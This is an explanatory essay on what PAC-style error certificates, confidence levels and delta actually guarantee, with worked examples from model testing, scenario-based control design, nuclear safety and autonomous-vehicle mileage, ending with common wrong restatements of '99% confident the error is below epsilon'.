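Suppose seven of 1,000 candidates pass the zero-error test and the developer wants a rate of at most 1%. Each certificate gets a failure level of 0.00007, which raises the upper limit on the true error from 1% to 2.06%. In the pool with 999 bad models, every candidate's true error is within this limit. The limit falls to 1.57% if 69 candidates pass and to 1.24% if 319 pass. The union bound would give a limit of 2.48% regardless of how many passed.

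Benjamini and Yekutieli also prove that the adjustment works for one-sided intervals under a form of positive dependence between the tests. This matters if a developer tests all her candidates on the same inputs, because the results are then not independent.

The union bound gives a stronger guarantee than control of the false coverage-statement rate. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that if all intervals are correct at once with probability 1 − alpha, then on average at least 1 − alpha of the selected ones are correct, but the reverse doesn't hold. A developer who reports 300 intervals with the false coverage-statement rate at 1% may often include a few false ones.

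With only one candidate, R is zero or one, so the adjustment leaves a selected interval at the original failure level q. If 1,000 companies each test one model at a delta of 0.01, each company meets the 1% limit, but 91% of all the models they certify could still be bad. If a regulator treated the 1,000 tests as one batch, the adjustment would apply to the whole group, but the 1% would still be an average that counts batches with no certificates as zero. If every model in the pool is bad, every certificate is false. A test that sometimes certifies bad models therefore can't limit the bad share of certified models without some assumption about the base rate.

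## Whether a reliable method justifies confidence in one model

Developers who don't know the base rate often reason directly from the method to the model:

1. On at most 1% of samples, the method returns a model whose true error exceeds 1%, whatever the data distribution.
2. This model came from the method.
3. So I may be 99% confident that this model's true error is at most 1%.

*Coherent frequentism* (2009) calls the last step "direct inference", which means reasoning from how often a property occurs in a population to how certain one should be that a particular member has it. If 1% of a factory's parts are defective and someone picks one at random, it is natural to put the chance that it is defective at 1%. That inference is much weaker if the part rattles, because the rattle may be a sign of a defect. The argument therefore needs another premise, roughly that nothing the developer knows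 distinguishes this case from the others covered by the 1% figure.

Many people who know exactly what a confidence level means still move from a method's reliability to confidence in a single result. As *Coherent frequentism* notes, they are often much more certain of an observed 99% interval than of a 50% interval from the same data. Part of this follows from logic, since a 99% upper limit on the true error is higher than a 50% limit from the same test, and nobody can consistently be less confident that the error is below the higher limit. But this only ranks the two claims, and doesn't imply that we should be 99% confident in one and 50% confident in the other.

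### Neyman's inductive behaviour

Neyman rejected the step from a reliable method to confidence in one result. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), he asked whether the confidence level is still the probability of being right once the sample has been drawn and the interval computed. His answer was "obviously in the negative", which *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes. Neyman (1956) explained that valid probability statements about random variables usually stop being valid when particular values replace the variables.

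Before a die is thrown, the probability that the result is at most five is 5/6. If the die lands on six, substituting the result gives "the probability that six is at most five is 5/6", which is absurd. Substituting the drawn sample into a PAC guarantee can produce the same absurdity, because the model's true error is then a constant, perhaps 1.3%. The inner probability remains meaningful after the substitution. A model with a true error of 1.3% has a 1.3% probability of erring on a new input, because the new input is still random.

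Neyman replaced belief with what he called inductive behaviour. In a 1941 passage that Morey and colleagues quote, he says that the user decides to "behave as if we actually knew" that the interval contains the true value. On this view, the reasoning ends with the derivation of the procedure. A developer who takes this view deploys the model as though its true error were at most 1%, without drawing any conclusion about how likely that is. *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy* (Lehmann, 1995) contrasts this with Fisher's inductive inference, which was meant to support conclusions about the population from the sample.

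Neyman's rule applies even when the long run consists of different problems, which strengthens the case for it. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests in her career, on different models and data distributions, each with fresh data and a delta of 0.01. The bound holds for each test whatever the distribution, so even without a prior she should expect at most 100 false certificates, and the chance of more than 150 is at most about one in a million.

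The rule does badly on samples that the developer can see are unusual. For the threshold learner, a gap of 0.02 or more occurs in about one sample in a thousand, and when the gap is exactly 0.02, the true error exceeds 1% half the time. A developer who committed to the original procedure is still supposed to act as if the true error were at most 1%. She could have chosen a better procedure, such as certifying an error of at most 0.99 times the gap, but Neyman's theory doesn't require her to. Neyman also didn't think there was a general way to decide which features of the sample to take into account. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* describes a conversation in Berkeley in the 1970s in which Neyman, by then retired, called conditioning on such features essentially impossible to define correctly.

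### Wolpert's objection to the conditioning

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert also thinks that learning guarantees don't give a probability for the model in hand, but he thinks users need one. In his notation, f is the target (the correct rule), m is the sample size and d is the data. The two quantities he contrasts are of the form

P(error > epsilon | f, m)

P(error > epsilon | d).

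A PAC guarantee treats the target as known and averages over the data sets that might have arisen. A user has the data but doesn't know the target, so Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls such results "backwards". According to Bayesian decision theory, she should choose between algorithms by their expected error given the data she has.

He adds that many published results don't state what they condition on, so readers have to go through the proofs to find that it is f and m. This makes it easy to read a bound as a statement about the model in hand. The complaint is relevant to the finite-class bound and to Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bounds, which extend it to many infinite classes. VC bounds replace the number of models with the class's VC dimension, which Sterkenburg (2024) defines in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* as the size of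 the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

The average posterior probability of a violation is at most delta under any prior on the allowed targets, so the objection doesn't apply to that average. It applies to using the average to infer the posterior probability for a particular d, because that inference requires a specific prior.

His objection is separate from his better-known no-free-lunch theorems, which concern error on inputs outside the training set, averaged uniformly over all possible targets. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with eight kinds of oatmeal, described by three yes-or-no features. If a learner has tasted six kinds, there are four ways to label the other two as tasty or not. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, both wrong in another, and one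 right in the remaining two. If all four cases are equally likely, every learner has an average error of 50% on the kinds it hasn't tasted.

The conditioning problem remains even when excluding the training inputs doesn't change the error. With continuous inputs, training inputs almost never recur, so the threshold learner's error outside the training set equals its true error, but its violation rate still depends on the gap. With discrete inputs, the two errors can be nearly equal. For 40 yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely and up to a million training examples, they differ on average by less than one in a million, according to a bound that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite.

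PAC guarantees are also compatible with a uniform average over targets. Forty yes-or-no features give 2^40 possible inputs and 2^(2^40) ways to label them, so a class of 2^20 models contains almost none of the possible targets. Anyone who believed all targets were equally likely would be nearly certain that the class did not contain a perfect model, as the guarantee assumes it does.

### Justifying a method relative to a class

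Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert asks for the wrong kind of justification. They question why there should be a probability distribution over targets. If the distribution describes someone's beliefs, that person has to defend them. If it describes physical chances, Wolpert has to explain what process generates learning problems and why its distribution would be uniform.

They then point out that many learning methods take two inputs, the data and a class of models that the user supplies. The class expresses what she is willing to assume, and theory can say how well the method does relative to it. For the method that picks the model with the fewest errors on n examples, they prove that, whatever the distribution,

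average true error ≤ true error of the best model in H + √(ln|H| / (2n)).

With 2^20 models and 100,000 examples, the last term is 0.83 percentage points. A method that picks the model with the most errors on the examples comes equally close to the worst model in the class. If the best and worst models differ substantially in error, a user therefore has a formal reason to prefer the ordinary method, even without assigning probabilities to targets. Sterkenburg describes such arguments as means-ends reasoning, in which the guarantee shows that a method serves the goal of low error under the user's assumptions.

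This rebuts the charge that theory gives no reason to prefer one method to another, but it mostly doesn't address the conditioning objection. The averages in these guarantees are taken over possible samples, before any particular sample is seen. The earlier learner that reverses its answers on one sample in 112 also has a guarantee relative to its class, even though its failures can be recognised.

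Sterkenburg and Grünwald also accept that the class of models needs support from outside the theory. They note that deep learning makes the method and the class harder to separate. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so the useful assumptions seem to come partly from the training algorithm. A developer can avoid this difficulty by testing the finished network on fresh inputs, because the test's delta doesn't depend on such a class.

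### Confidence as a betting price

Some statisticians argue, without using a prior, that a method's reliability can justify confidence in a single result. In *Epistemic confidence in the observed confidence interval*, Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2023) call confidence epistemic if it applies to the observed interval, and use betting to decide when it does.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certificate is true. Someone who is 99% confident in the certificate would price the ticket at 99 cents, and would price a ticket that pays $1 if the certificate is false at 1 cent. In the classical Dutch Book argument, an opponent can combine bets at inconsistent prices so that the seller is certain to lose. These two prices are consistent because they add up to $1, but they can still be poor prices, as in Buehler's betting game, where Paula profited by betting only on wide gaps.

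Pawitan and colleagues therefore use a stronger, market-based version, in which the price must also be safe from outsiders who exploit unused information in a relevant subset. If there is no such subset, nobody who sees only the data can find a bet that makes money on average whatever the truth is, and 99 cents is a defensible price for the certificate in hand. The absence of a relevant subset is the premise missing from the original argument, and it can sometimes be proved mathematically.

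The criterion handles the unusual sample well. When the gap is 0.02, the 1-cent ticket pays half of the time, so the developer must lower the stated confidence from 99% to 50%. A shortage of night images in an image test isn't a relevant subset, so the 1-cent price still holds in that case.

PAC guarantees complicate this in two ways. First, delta is only an upper bound on the probability of failure, so it supports a price of at least 99 cents, not exactly 99 cents. Someone who sells 99-cent tickets on a claim that is practically always true loses almost a cent on each. Second, the outsider may know something that isn't in the sample. If she knows that 999 of 1,000 candidates are bad, as in the earlier pool, she can buy the 1-cent ticket against every model that passes the zero-error test. She spends about 7 cents on the whole pool and collects about $6.20.

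A defender can answer that anyone who knows the base rate should use Bayes' rule, and that epistemic confidence is for people who don't know it. This is reasonable, but it makes the 99% depend on the developer's ignorance as well as on the method. The betting price is even more fragile when delta is 10^−9, because a one-in-a-million chance that someone mixed up the test files makes the ticket that pays if the certificate is false worth a thousand times its price.

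### Cournot's principle

Another defence avoids degrees of confidence in the single case. Under Cournot's principle, one may assume that an event will not happen if it was specified in advance and has a very small probability. The developer specifies the event, a violation, before drawing the sample. Its probability is at most delta under every allowed distribution, so if delta is small enough, she accepts the certificate as true.

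The event must be named in advance, because any sequence of day and night images she draws will be very improbable. If 10% of images are taken at night, the most probable sequence in a test of 459 is all day, and even that has a probability of about 10^−21.

Neyman's long-run argument uses the same principle. The mathematics shows only that the probability of more than 150 false certificates in 10,000 tests is at most about one in a million. To expect no more than 150 in her actual career, the developer has to treat that one improbable event as one that won't happen. Someone who rejects every inference from a small probability to a single case therefore can't draw practical conclusions from long-run rates either.

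A delta of 0.01 is too large for this purpose, since events with a probability of 1% happen all the time. The French mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million as negligible on the human scale, and a delta of 10^−9 is well below that. Lowering delta from 0.01 to 10^−9 increases the number of inputs the zero-error test needs from 459 to 2,062. The developer can then accept a million certificates with at most a 0.1% chance that any of them is false.

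A very small delta, such as 10^−9, also protects against unusual samples. Among samples with a feature that occurs at least once in ten million samples, the violation rate is at most 1%, because 10^−9 divided by 10^−7 is 0.01. Rarer features can still raise the rate well above that. For example, if the threshold learner receives 2,062 examples and the gap is 0.02, the violation rate is again 50%. But gaps that wide have a probability of about 3.5 × 10^−17, so the developer should first suspect that the inputs weren't independent or weren't uniform. Cournot's principle supports this suspicion, since under it she can reject assumptions that made a pre-specified event practically impossible.

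Lowering delta can make a passing model likely to be good even when most candidates are bad. Among the 1,000 candidates with one good model, the 2,062-input test reduces the proportion of passing models that are bad from 91% to about one in a million, although the good model then passes only 13% of the time. If every candidate has a true error of 1.1%, every model that passes still violates the error bound, but a pass occurs only about once in eight billion tests.

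### The reference class problem

Applying a long-run rate to one case requires choosing which long run to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Morey and colleagues adapt an example from the logician John Venn about the probability that Jane, an African-American woman, will die of cancer. The rates for women, for African-Americans and for African-American women all differ, and grouping her by profession or city would give other rates. The narrowest class contains only Jane, so its rate is either 0 or 1, depending on whether she dies of cancer.

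They show that the problem remains without the word "probability" by inventing the word "bunky". An interval is 95% bunky if it came from a procedure that is right 95% of the time. From ten observations with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, Student's method gives a 95% bunky interval from 0.1 to 0.4. If the population's standard deviation is then found to be 0.15, the same interval is also 99.8% bunky, because intervals from samples that overestimate the standard deviation by this much contain the true mean 99.8% of the time. Using the known standard deviation gives a narrower interval, from 0.16 to 0.34, which lies inside the first and is also 95% bunky. If bunkiness were a probability, the two 95% figures would leave no chance that the mean was in the outer interval but outside the inner one.

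Egon Pearson, Neyman's collaborator, saw no inconsistency in such results as long as each probability is taken to describe the rule it was calculated for. A contradiction appears only when someone applies that probability to a particular interval.

A certified model has the same problem. Suppose a company tests 2,000 candidates with the zero-error test. Half come from a random search and include 999 bad models. The other half were built by hand and include 500. As before, bad models have a true error of 1.1% and good ones 0.1%. One model from the random search passes, and all of these rates apply to it:

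| Series to which the model belongs | Share of violations, on average |
|---|---|
| All tests by the company | 0.47% |
| All models the company certifies | 2.9% |
| Certified models from the random search | 91% |
| This model with this sample | 0% or 100% |

Delta limits only the 0.47% figure. The other figures are equally correct, and 91% is much more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that class is the candidates from the random search, but the company would know the 91% figure only if it had measured the true errors of many of them. Dividing the models further by architecture or training data might be more informative, but each group would have too few cases to estimate a rate.

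### Where the positions part

Everyone in this dispute accepts the theorem and agrees that the model came from the method. Neyman thinks the developer needs a rule for acting, not a probability for the individual case. Wolpert thinks a rational choice requires that probability and that only a prior can provide it. Pawitan and colleagues agree that people need a number for the observed claim, but they would derive it from the method, provided no relevant subset undermines that number. Under Cournot's principle, the developer may accept the certificate outright, but only when delta is tiny.

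These differences don't always matter. For the threshold learner with a gap of 0.02, a flat prior and the long-run rate at that gap both give 50%. The differences matter most for a clean test at a delta of 0.01 when nobody knows where the candidate came from. Neyman would let the developer act on the certificate without saying how probable it is, and a defender of epistemic confidence could price a $1 bet on it at 99 cents. Wolpert would ask for a prior, while Cournot's principle would not apply because 1% is too large.

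At a delta of 10^−9, the disagreement nearly disappears if the only possible true error rates are 1.1% and 0.1%. After 2,062 answers without an error, a Bayesian would still give the certificate more than a 1% chance of being false only if she had started with odds of more than about ten million to one that the model's error rate was 1.1%.

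## Combining epsilon and delta in a safety decision

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model may want a single figure, the probability of an error on the next input. Epsilon and delta together give an upper bound on that probability.

1. Let v be the probability of drawing a sample on which the learner returns a model with true error above epsilon. The guarantee says that v is at most delta.
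2. On those samples, the model errs on the next input with probability at most 1. On all others, it errs with probability at most epsilon.
3. The average over samples is therefore at most v + (1 − v)·epsilon. This grows with v, so it is largest when v equals delta.

P over S and x of (h_S errs on x) ≤ epsilon·(1 − delta) + delta.

If epsilon and delta are both 0.01, the chance of an error on the first input, averaged over samples, is at most 1.99%. If epsilon is one in a million and delta is still 0.01, the ceiling is 1.0001%, almost all of it due to delta. By this argument, a developer who advertises "at most one error in a million, with 99% confidence" has shown only that the average chance of an error on the first input is at most about 1%.

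Delta matters less when the same model handles many inputs, because the developer runs the risk of a bad sample only once. The chance of at least one error in N inputs is at most delta + (1 − delta)·(1 − (1 − epsilon)^N). With the same epsilon and delta, this bound is 1.1% for a thousand inputs and about 64% for a million, where nearly all of it comes from epsilon.

By contrast, the average number of errors over a million uses is at most about 10,001, and 10,000 of those come from the 1% of training samples that might produce a model that is wrong every time. Users would notice such a model and withdraw it long before the millionth input, though that would be too late if its first error were a disaster.

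### How loose the ceiling is

The second step assumes a true error of 100% whenever the guarantee is violated, because the guarantee doesn't limit how far the true error can exceed epsilon. The threshold learner with 459 examples has an average true error of about 0.22%, a ninth of the 1.99% ceiling. When its true error exceeds epsilon, it averages about 1.2%. On the other samples, it is usually well below epsilon.

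The ceiling can't be lowered for learners in general, though, because a learner with a true error of exactly 1% on most samples and 100% on the rest would reach it. The learner that reverses its answers on one sample in 112 has an average true error of about 1.04%, nearly all of it from samples on which it is wrong almost every time.

For the zero-error test, the relevant event is that a model passes and then errs on the next input. A model with true error p does this with probability p(1 − p)^459. If p is high, the model almost never passes, and if p is low, it seldom errs afterwards. The probability is largest at p = 1/460, where it is about 0.08%, or one twenty-fifth of the 1.99% ceiling.

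For a test with n inputs, the maximum is about 0.37/n. Bringing it below one in a million takes about 368,000 error-free answers. Using only epsilon and delta would require about 17.7 million, even with the best split between the two.

In all of these figures, a model that fails the test contributes no errors. The figures don't bound how often certified models err, which depends on the base rate.

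### The price of a smaller delta

The number of inputs in the zero-error test is approximately ln(1/delta)/epsilon. Lowering delta from 0.01 to one in a million therefore only triples the test, from 459 inputs to 1,375. In the finite-class calculation the same change raised the requirement by only half, because most of the examples there were due to the size of the class. Lowering epsilon is far more expensive:

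| Epsilon | Delta | Inputs for the zero-error test | Combined ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 459 | 1.99% |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,375 | 1.0001% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 4.6 million | 1.0001% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 million | 0.0002% |

The second and third rows have the same combined ceiling, but one requires over 3,000 times as many samples. It therefore makes sense to lower delta until it is small compared with epsilon, after which lowering it further barely changes the ceiling.

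Because of the logarithm, dividing delta among many claims also requires relatively few extra samples. Devonport and colleagues split delta across pairs of state and control input, and even 10,000 pairs would add only 9.2 to the logarithm in each pair's sample size.

### The scenario approach

Control engineers use this reasoning in the scenario approach to design controllers for machines whose physical parameters they know only roughly. They draw N possible versions of the machine at random, called scenarios, and find the optimal design among those that meet the requirements in all N. This design fails in at most a fraction epsilon of all possible scenarios, with probability at least 1 − beta over the N draws, where beta plays the role of delta.

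Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of scenarios for convex problems, a broad class that computers can solve efficiently:

N ≥ (2/epsilon)·(ln(1/beta) + d),

where d is the number of quantities the engineer is free to choose. In their example, a device cancels the effect of noise on a system with four uncertain parameters. Two settings of the device and a bound on its performance make d equal to 3. With epsilon at 0.01 and beta at 10^−10, the formula gives 5,206 scenarios. A beta of 0.01 would take 1,522 and a beta of 10^−20 would take 9,811. Campi and colleagues describe 10^−10 and 10^−20 as "in practice zero" and treat the resulting guarantee as holding with probability 1. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) reports that values as low as 10^−12 are common.

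The formula is a simplification of an exact condition that Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), established:

sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i)·epsilon^i·(1 − epsilon)^(N−i) ≤ beta,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With d = 1, this is (1 − epsilon)^N ≤ beta, the same calculation as in the zero-error test. With d = 3, it reduces the 5,206 scenarios to about 2,900. For one class of problems the left-hand side is exactly the probability of a violation, so the condition can't be improved without further assumptions.

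Such problems also show how much the combined ceiling can overstate the risk. *The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) fits the narrowest straight band that contains the data from all 100 simulated patients. The claim that at most 11% of future patients fall outside the band has a delta of 0.00077, which gives a combined ceiling of 11.1%. But the average share outside is 3/101, or about 3%, for any distribution of patients that has a density. The gap arises because the true share is far below 11% on most samples, and violations contribute almost nothing to it.

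A tiny beta also lets engineers compare many designs. If they choose among 1,000 designs after seeing the results, each with a beta of 10^−7, the probability that any guarantee fails is still at most one in 10,000, by the union bound. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tunes a controller over many rounds and uses a smaller confidence parameter in each successive round, while the number of scenarios per round grows only slowly. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) likewise calls the parameter "inexpensive to tighten".

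The number of scenarios can still matter when each one adds a constraint to a hard optimisation problem. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* gives the example of semidefinite programs, where each constraint involves a whole matrix and a problem with many thousands of constraints can be impractical to solve.

Newer versions compute the error limit from the data. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, count the smallest number of scenarios that would have led to the same design, and a higher count gives a higher limit. They also certify properties that the engineer didn't design for. For example, she may design a controller to be stable and later ask how often it is stable with a safety margin. She can get a valid limit without new data by adding the scenarios that lack the margin to the original count.

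### Doubts that delta leaves out

A beta of 10^−10 is credible as a statement about random draws from the stated distribution. But like the chance of mixed-up test files, the chance that the scenarios weren't independent or came from the wrong distribution is not included in beta. If that chance is one in a thousand, it is ten million times as large as beta.

Campi and colleagues (2021) accept that the assumption of an unchanging distribution often holds only approximately or for a limited time. They give investment returns as an example, and mention opponents who change the inputs to mislead a classifier. Independence can be approximate too. One of their suggestions is to replace correlated observations with forecast errors, which are often only weakly correlated.

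The doubt is different when a computer draws the scenarios. In the noise-cancelling example, the program samples uniformly from ranges the engineers chose, so the draws can be almost perfectly independent. But epsilon is then a share of those ranges, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often real machines fall in the 1% where the design performs worse than promised. Campi and colleagues note in the 2009 paper that the distribution sometimes reflects only the relative importance engineers give to different cases.

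If the probability of any set of inputs changes by at most s between testing and real use, the model's error in use is at most epsilon + s. Replacing one input in a hundred with an unfamiliar kind can therefore add one percentage point to the error, however small delta is.

Making delta negligible is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and removes one source of risk. But 10^−10 should not be quoted as the probability that the system is unsafe, and further effort is better spent on the sampling assumptions.

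### Two-level claims in safety engineering

Nuclear engineers use a two-level standard with much larger numbers. Under the "95/95" criterion, an analyst must show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of an accident's possible outcomes stay within a limit, such as a maximum temperature for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. The analyst runs a computer simulation of the accident 59 times with randomly drawn inputs. If more than 5% of outcomes exceeded the limit, the probability that all 59 runs stayed within it would be below 0.95^59, or about 0.048. This is the zero-error test with epsilon and delta both set to 0.05.

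The combined ceiling is 9.75%. If the analyst reports the highest temperature from the 59 runs instead of comparing them with a fixed limit, the next run has a 1/60 chance, or 1.7%, of exceeding that temperature, because each of the 60 runs is equally likely to be the hottest. Raising the confidence to 99% would take 90 runs. These percentages apply only once the accident has begun. The probability of the accident itself is a separate part of the safety argument.

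For self-driving cars, epsilon has to be so small that testing becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, compares automated vehicles with American drivers, whose driving led to 32,719 deaths in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering magazine's account of the study, a vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take about 3.9 million miles without one.

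The required mileage again depends more on epsilon than on delta. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% brings the total to 422 million miles, while halving the target fatality rate at 95% confidence brings it to 550 million.

With delta at 0.05, combining epsilon and delta gives an absurdly high upper bound on the probability of a death in the next mile, slightly above 5%. If each mile is an independent trial, the probability of passing the test and then having a fatal crash in the next mile is at most about 1.3 in a billion, roughly 37 million times lower than that bound. A regulator could reasonably accept a delta of 0.05 here, provided she doesn't treat it as a 5% chance of a fatal crash.

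*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety specialists, defends this sort of calculation even though its assumptions of unchanging conditions "are normally wrong", because a safety claim that lacks enough evidence under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic under real ones. It also argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence, since nobody develops a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence before it reaches the road.

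### From confidence to a probability of failure

Someone who has to add the risk of a software failure to other risks needs a probability, which a confidence level attached to a limit doesn't provide. Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other software reliability researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference to provide one.

Suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − x that a system's failure rate is at most y, and is willing to say nothing else. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The probability of failure on the next use is then

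x + y − xy.

This has the same form as the ceiling from epsilon and delta, with x in place of delta, but x is the assessor's belief about this particular system, while delta is a probability over samples. Under this formula, an assessor must be 99.91% sure of a limit of one in 10,000 to claim a failure probability of one in a thousand.

Test results can make up for much weaker beliefs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that the method considers every prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, updates each one on the evidence, and reports the least favourable answer. Suppose that before the zero-error test an assessor is 90% sure that a model's true error is at most 0.1%, and the model then makes no errors on 459 inputs. The least favourable prior has two parts:

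1. The 90% sits at exactly 0.1%, the highest value the assessor's belief allows.
2. The other 10% sits at about 0.33%. Putting it higher would be less pessimistic, because a much worse model would hardly ever have given 459 correct answers.

Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.11% that the model errs on the next input. Repeating the calculation for weaker beliefs gives:

| Belief that the true error is at most 0.1% | Worst-case chance of an error on the next input, before the test | After 459 correct answers |
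|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.67% |

Even a 1% belief is enough for a useful answer, but without any such belief the worst case stays at 100%, because the prior could put almost all its probability on the model always erring.

The method suits a safety decision because its answer applies to the system and the evidence at hand. The assessor has to justify the belief she states, but she doesn't have to invent the rest of a prior. A developer whose earlier models nearly all had errors around 2% may not be able to justify even the 1%, and the method can't detect an overstated belief. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which Salako and Zhao relax. They cite work by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that applies the same approach to a longer period of use, finding the smallest probability that the next m runs all succeed.

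### Certificates for learned policies and language models

Recent certificates for AI systems often limit an average score, so their numbers can't go straight into the combined ceiling. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, certify policies that control simulated walking and running robots. Delta is a probability over draws of T trajectories, each a record of one attempt at the task. In place of a fixed epsilon, the theorem gives a lower bound on the average reward that policies drawn from the learner's distribution Q will earn. The gap between this bound and the reward estimated from the trajectories is proportional to

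√[ τ·(KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(√2/delta)) / T ],

where τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps the system takes to forget its starting state. It appears because successive steps of a trajectory aren't independent.

If the divergence is 100, lowering delta from 0.01 to one in a million widens the gap by only about 4%. Underestimating the mixing time by a factor of ten shrinks the gap by a factor of more than three, and the stated bound may then be invalid. Delta does not account for uncertainty in the mixing time, which nobody knows exactly. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how long rewards stay correlated, check it against other signals and keep the highest estimate so far. They also tried fixed values from 1 to 1,000 and found that the certificates remained informative even when the value was probably much too high.

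The algorithm updates its certificate every 20,000 steps, so a run of a million steps produces 50 certificates. If a developer quotes the best of them, the union bound requires dividing delta by 50, which adds only 3.9 to the logarithm. A high average reward doesn't bound the probability of a crash unless the reward measures only crashes.

The language-model tests by Chittepu and colleagues, described earlier, have the same limitation. With a delta of 0.1 over draws of the data, they limit only an average harmfulness score, which can be low even if a few answers are very harmful. Suppose a similar test instead limited the share of harmful answers to one in a thousand, with delta still at 0.1. The combined upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer to the next prompt would be about 10%, and a stricter limit on the share of harmful answers would hardly change it. Lowering delta to 0.001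 would reduce the bound to 0.2% and would require three times as many prompts if the test's size grows with ln(1/delta).

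## Wrong restatements of "99% confident the error is below epsilon"

Suppose a model makes no errors on 459 fresh inputs, and the developer reports that she is 99% confident its true error is at most 1%. She doesn't specify what either number is a percentage of, so people can easily change the meaning when they repeat her claim. The restatements below sound similar, but none follows from the test.

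### "There is a 99% probability that this model is safe"

"There is a 99% probability that this model's true error is at most 1%" uses the 99% as the probability that a claim about one model is true, when it originally described how the test performs over possible samples. The probability that the claim is true is a posterior probability, which requires a prior. A developer whose earlier models mostly had errors around 2% might give this model only a 10% probability of having a true error of at most 1%, even after it made no errors on the test.

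The restatement also adds the word "safe". True error counts all wrong answers equally, so a model that reads prescriptions could have a true error of 0.5% and make a tenfold dosing mistake every time it errs.

A correct version is "if this model's true error were above 1%, it would have had less than a 1% chance of passing". Shortening this to "there is less than a 1% chance that its true error is above 1%" reverses the condition and repeats the original mistake. A developer can state a probability for the model's true error if she also states her prior. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true error is at most 1% is 99%.

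### Mistaking delta for an error rate

"The model is right 99% of the time" is wrong as an explanation of delta. It is close to the certified claim, but the 99% comes from epsilon. The mistake is hard to notice when both numbers are 0.01. If the developer lowers delta to 0.001, the test needs 688 inputs instead of 459, but the certified accuracy is still at least 99%, not 99.9%. She could instead say, "The model is certified to be right on at least 99% of inputs, and delta limits the chance that a model below that standard passes."

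"Any given input has a 1% chance of failure because delta is 1%" makes the same substitution and also wrongly assumes that the guarantee applies to each input separately. Even epsilon doesn't, because true error is an average over the data distribution. Suppose 10% of images are taken at night and a model with a true error of 1% makes all its mistakes on them. It is then wrong on 10% of night images and no day images. If the model always gives the same answer to the same image, it is either always right or always wrong on that image.

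The correct statement is "if the certificate is true, a random input from the data distribution has at most a 1% chance of causing an error". A bound that also allows for the certificate being false has to combine epsilon and delta.

### Counting the wrong cases

"99% of the models we certified meet the bound" is a claim about the models that passed, but delta limits false certificates as a share of all models tested. In the earlier pool with one good model among 1,000 candidates, about 91% of the models that pass are bad. The developer can say that she expects at most 1% of the models she tests to be falsely certified. If she also reports how many of them passed, readers can judge how large a share of the certificates could be false.

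"99% of future test results will fall below epsilon" confuses the true error with the error rate measured in a new sample. If epsilon is 1%, the certificate is correct for a model with a true error of 0.9%. But in about 40% of new tests with 459 inputs, that model would make at least five errors, a measured rate above 1%. A correct version is "if the certificate is true, the long-run error rate on inputs from this distribution is at most 1%, though a single batch may show a higher rate".

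Researchers make a similar mistake about confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies by Geoff Cumming and others of about 740 researchers in psychology, behavioural science and medicine. These studies identified a belief that about 95% of future sample means will fall inside the original 95% interval, but the true figure is about 83.4%. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the first mean, which also has random error. The difference between two sample means therefore has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single mean, so the interval covers only 1.39 standard deviations of that difference on each side.

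### "A model certified at 99.9% is safer than one certified at 99%"

The 99.9% describes how strict the test was, and the same model can pass both tests. The pool a model came from can matter more than the difference in strictness. A model that passes the 99.9% test but comes from the pool with 999 bad candidates still has about a 50% chance of being bad, while a model that passes the 99% test and comes from a pool that is half bad has about a 1% chance.

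The comparison is also misleading when the two certificates have different values of epsilon. With the amount of data fixed, a higher confidence level requires a larger epsilon, which is a weaker claim about the error. After 459 answers with no errors, the upper limit on the true error is 1.0% at 99% confidence and 1.5% at 99.9%.

Some students wrongly think that a higher confidence level makes an interval narrower. Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018), in *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, asked 101 students, mostly postgraduates, to adjust the width of an interval to match different confidence levels. A quarter of them made the interval narrower as the level rose.

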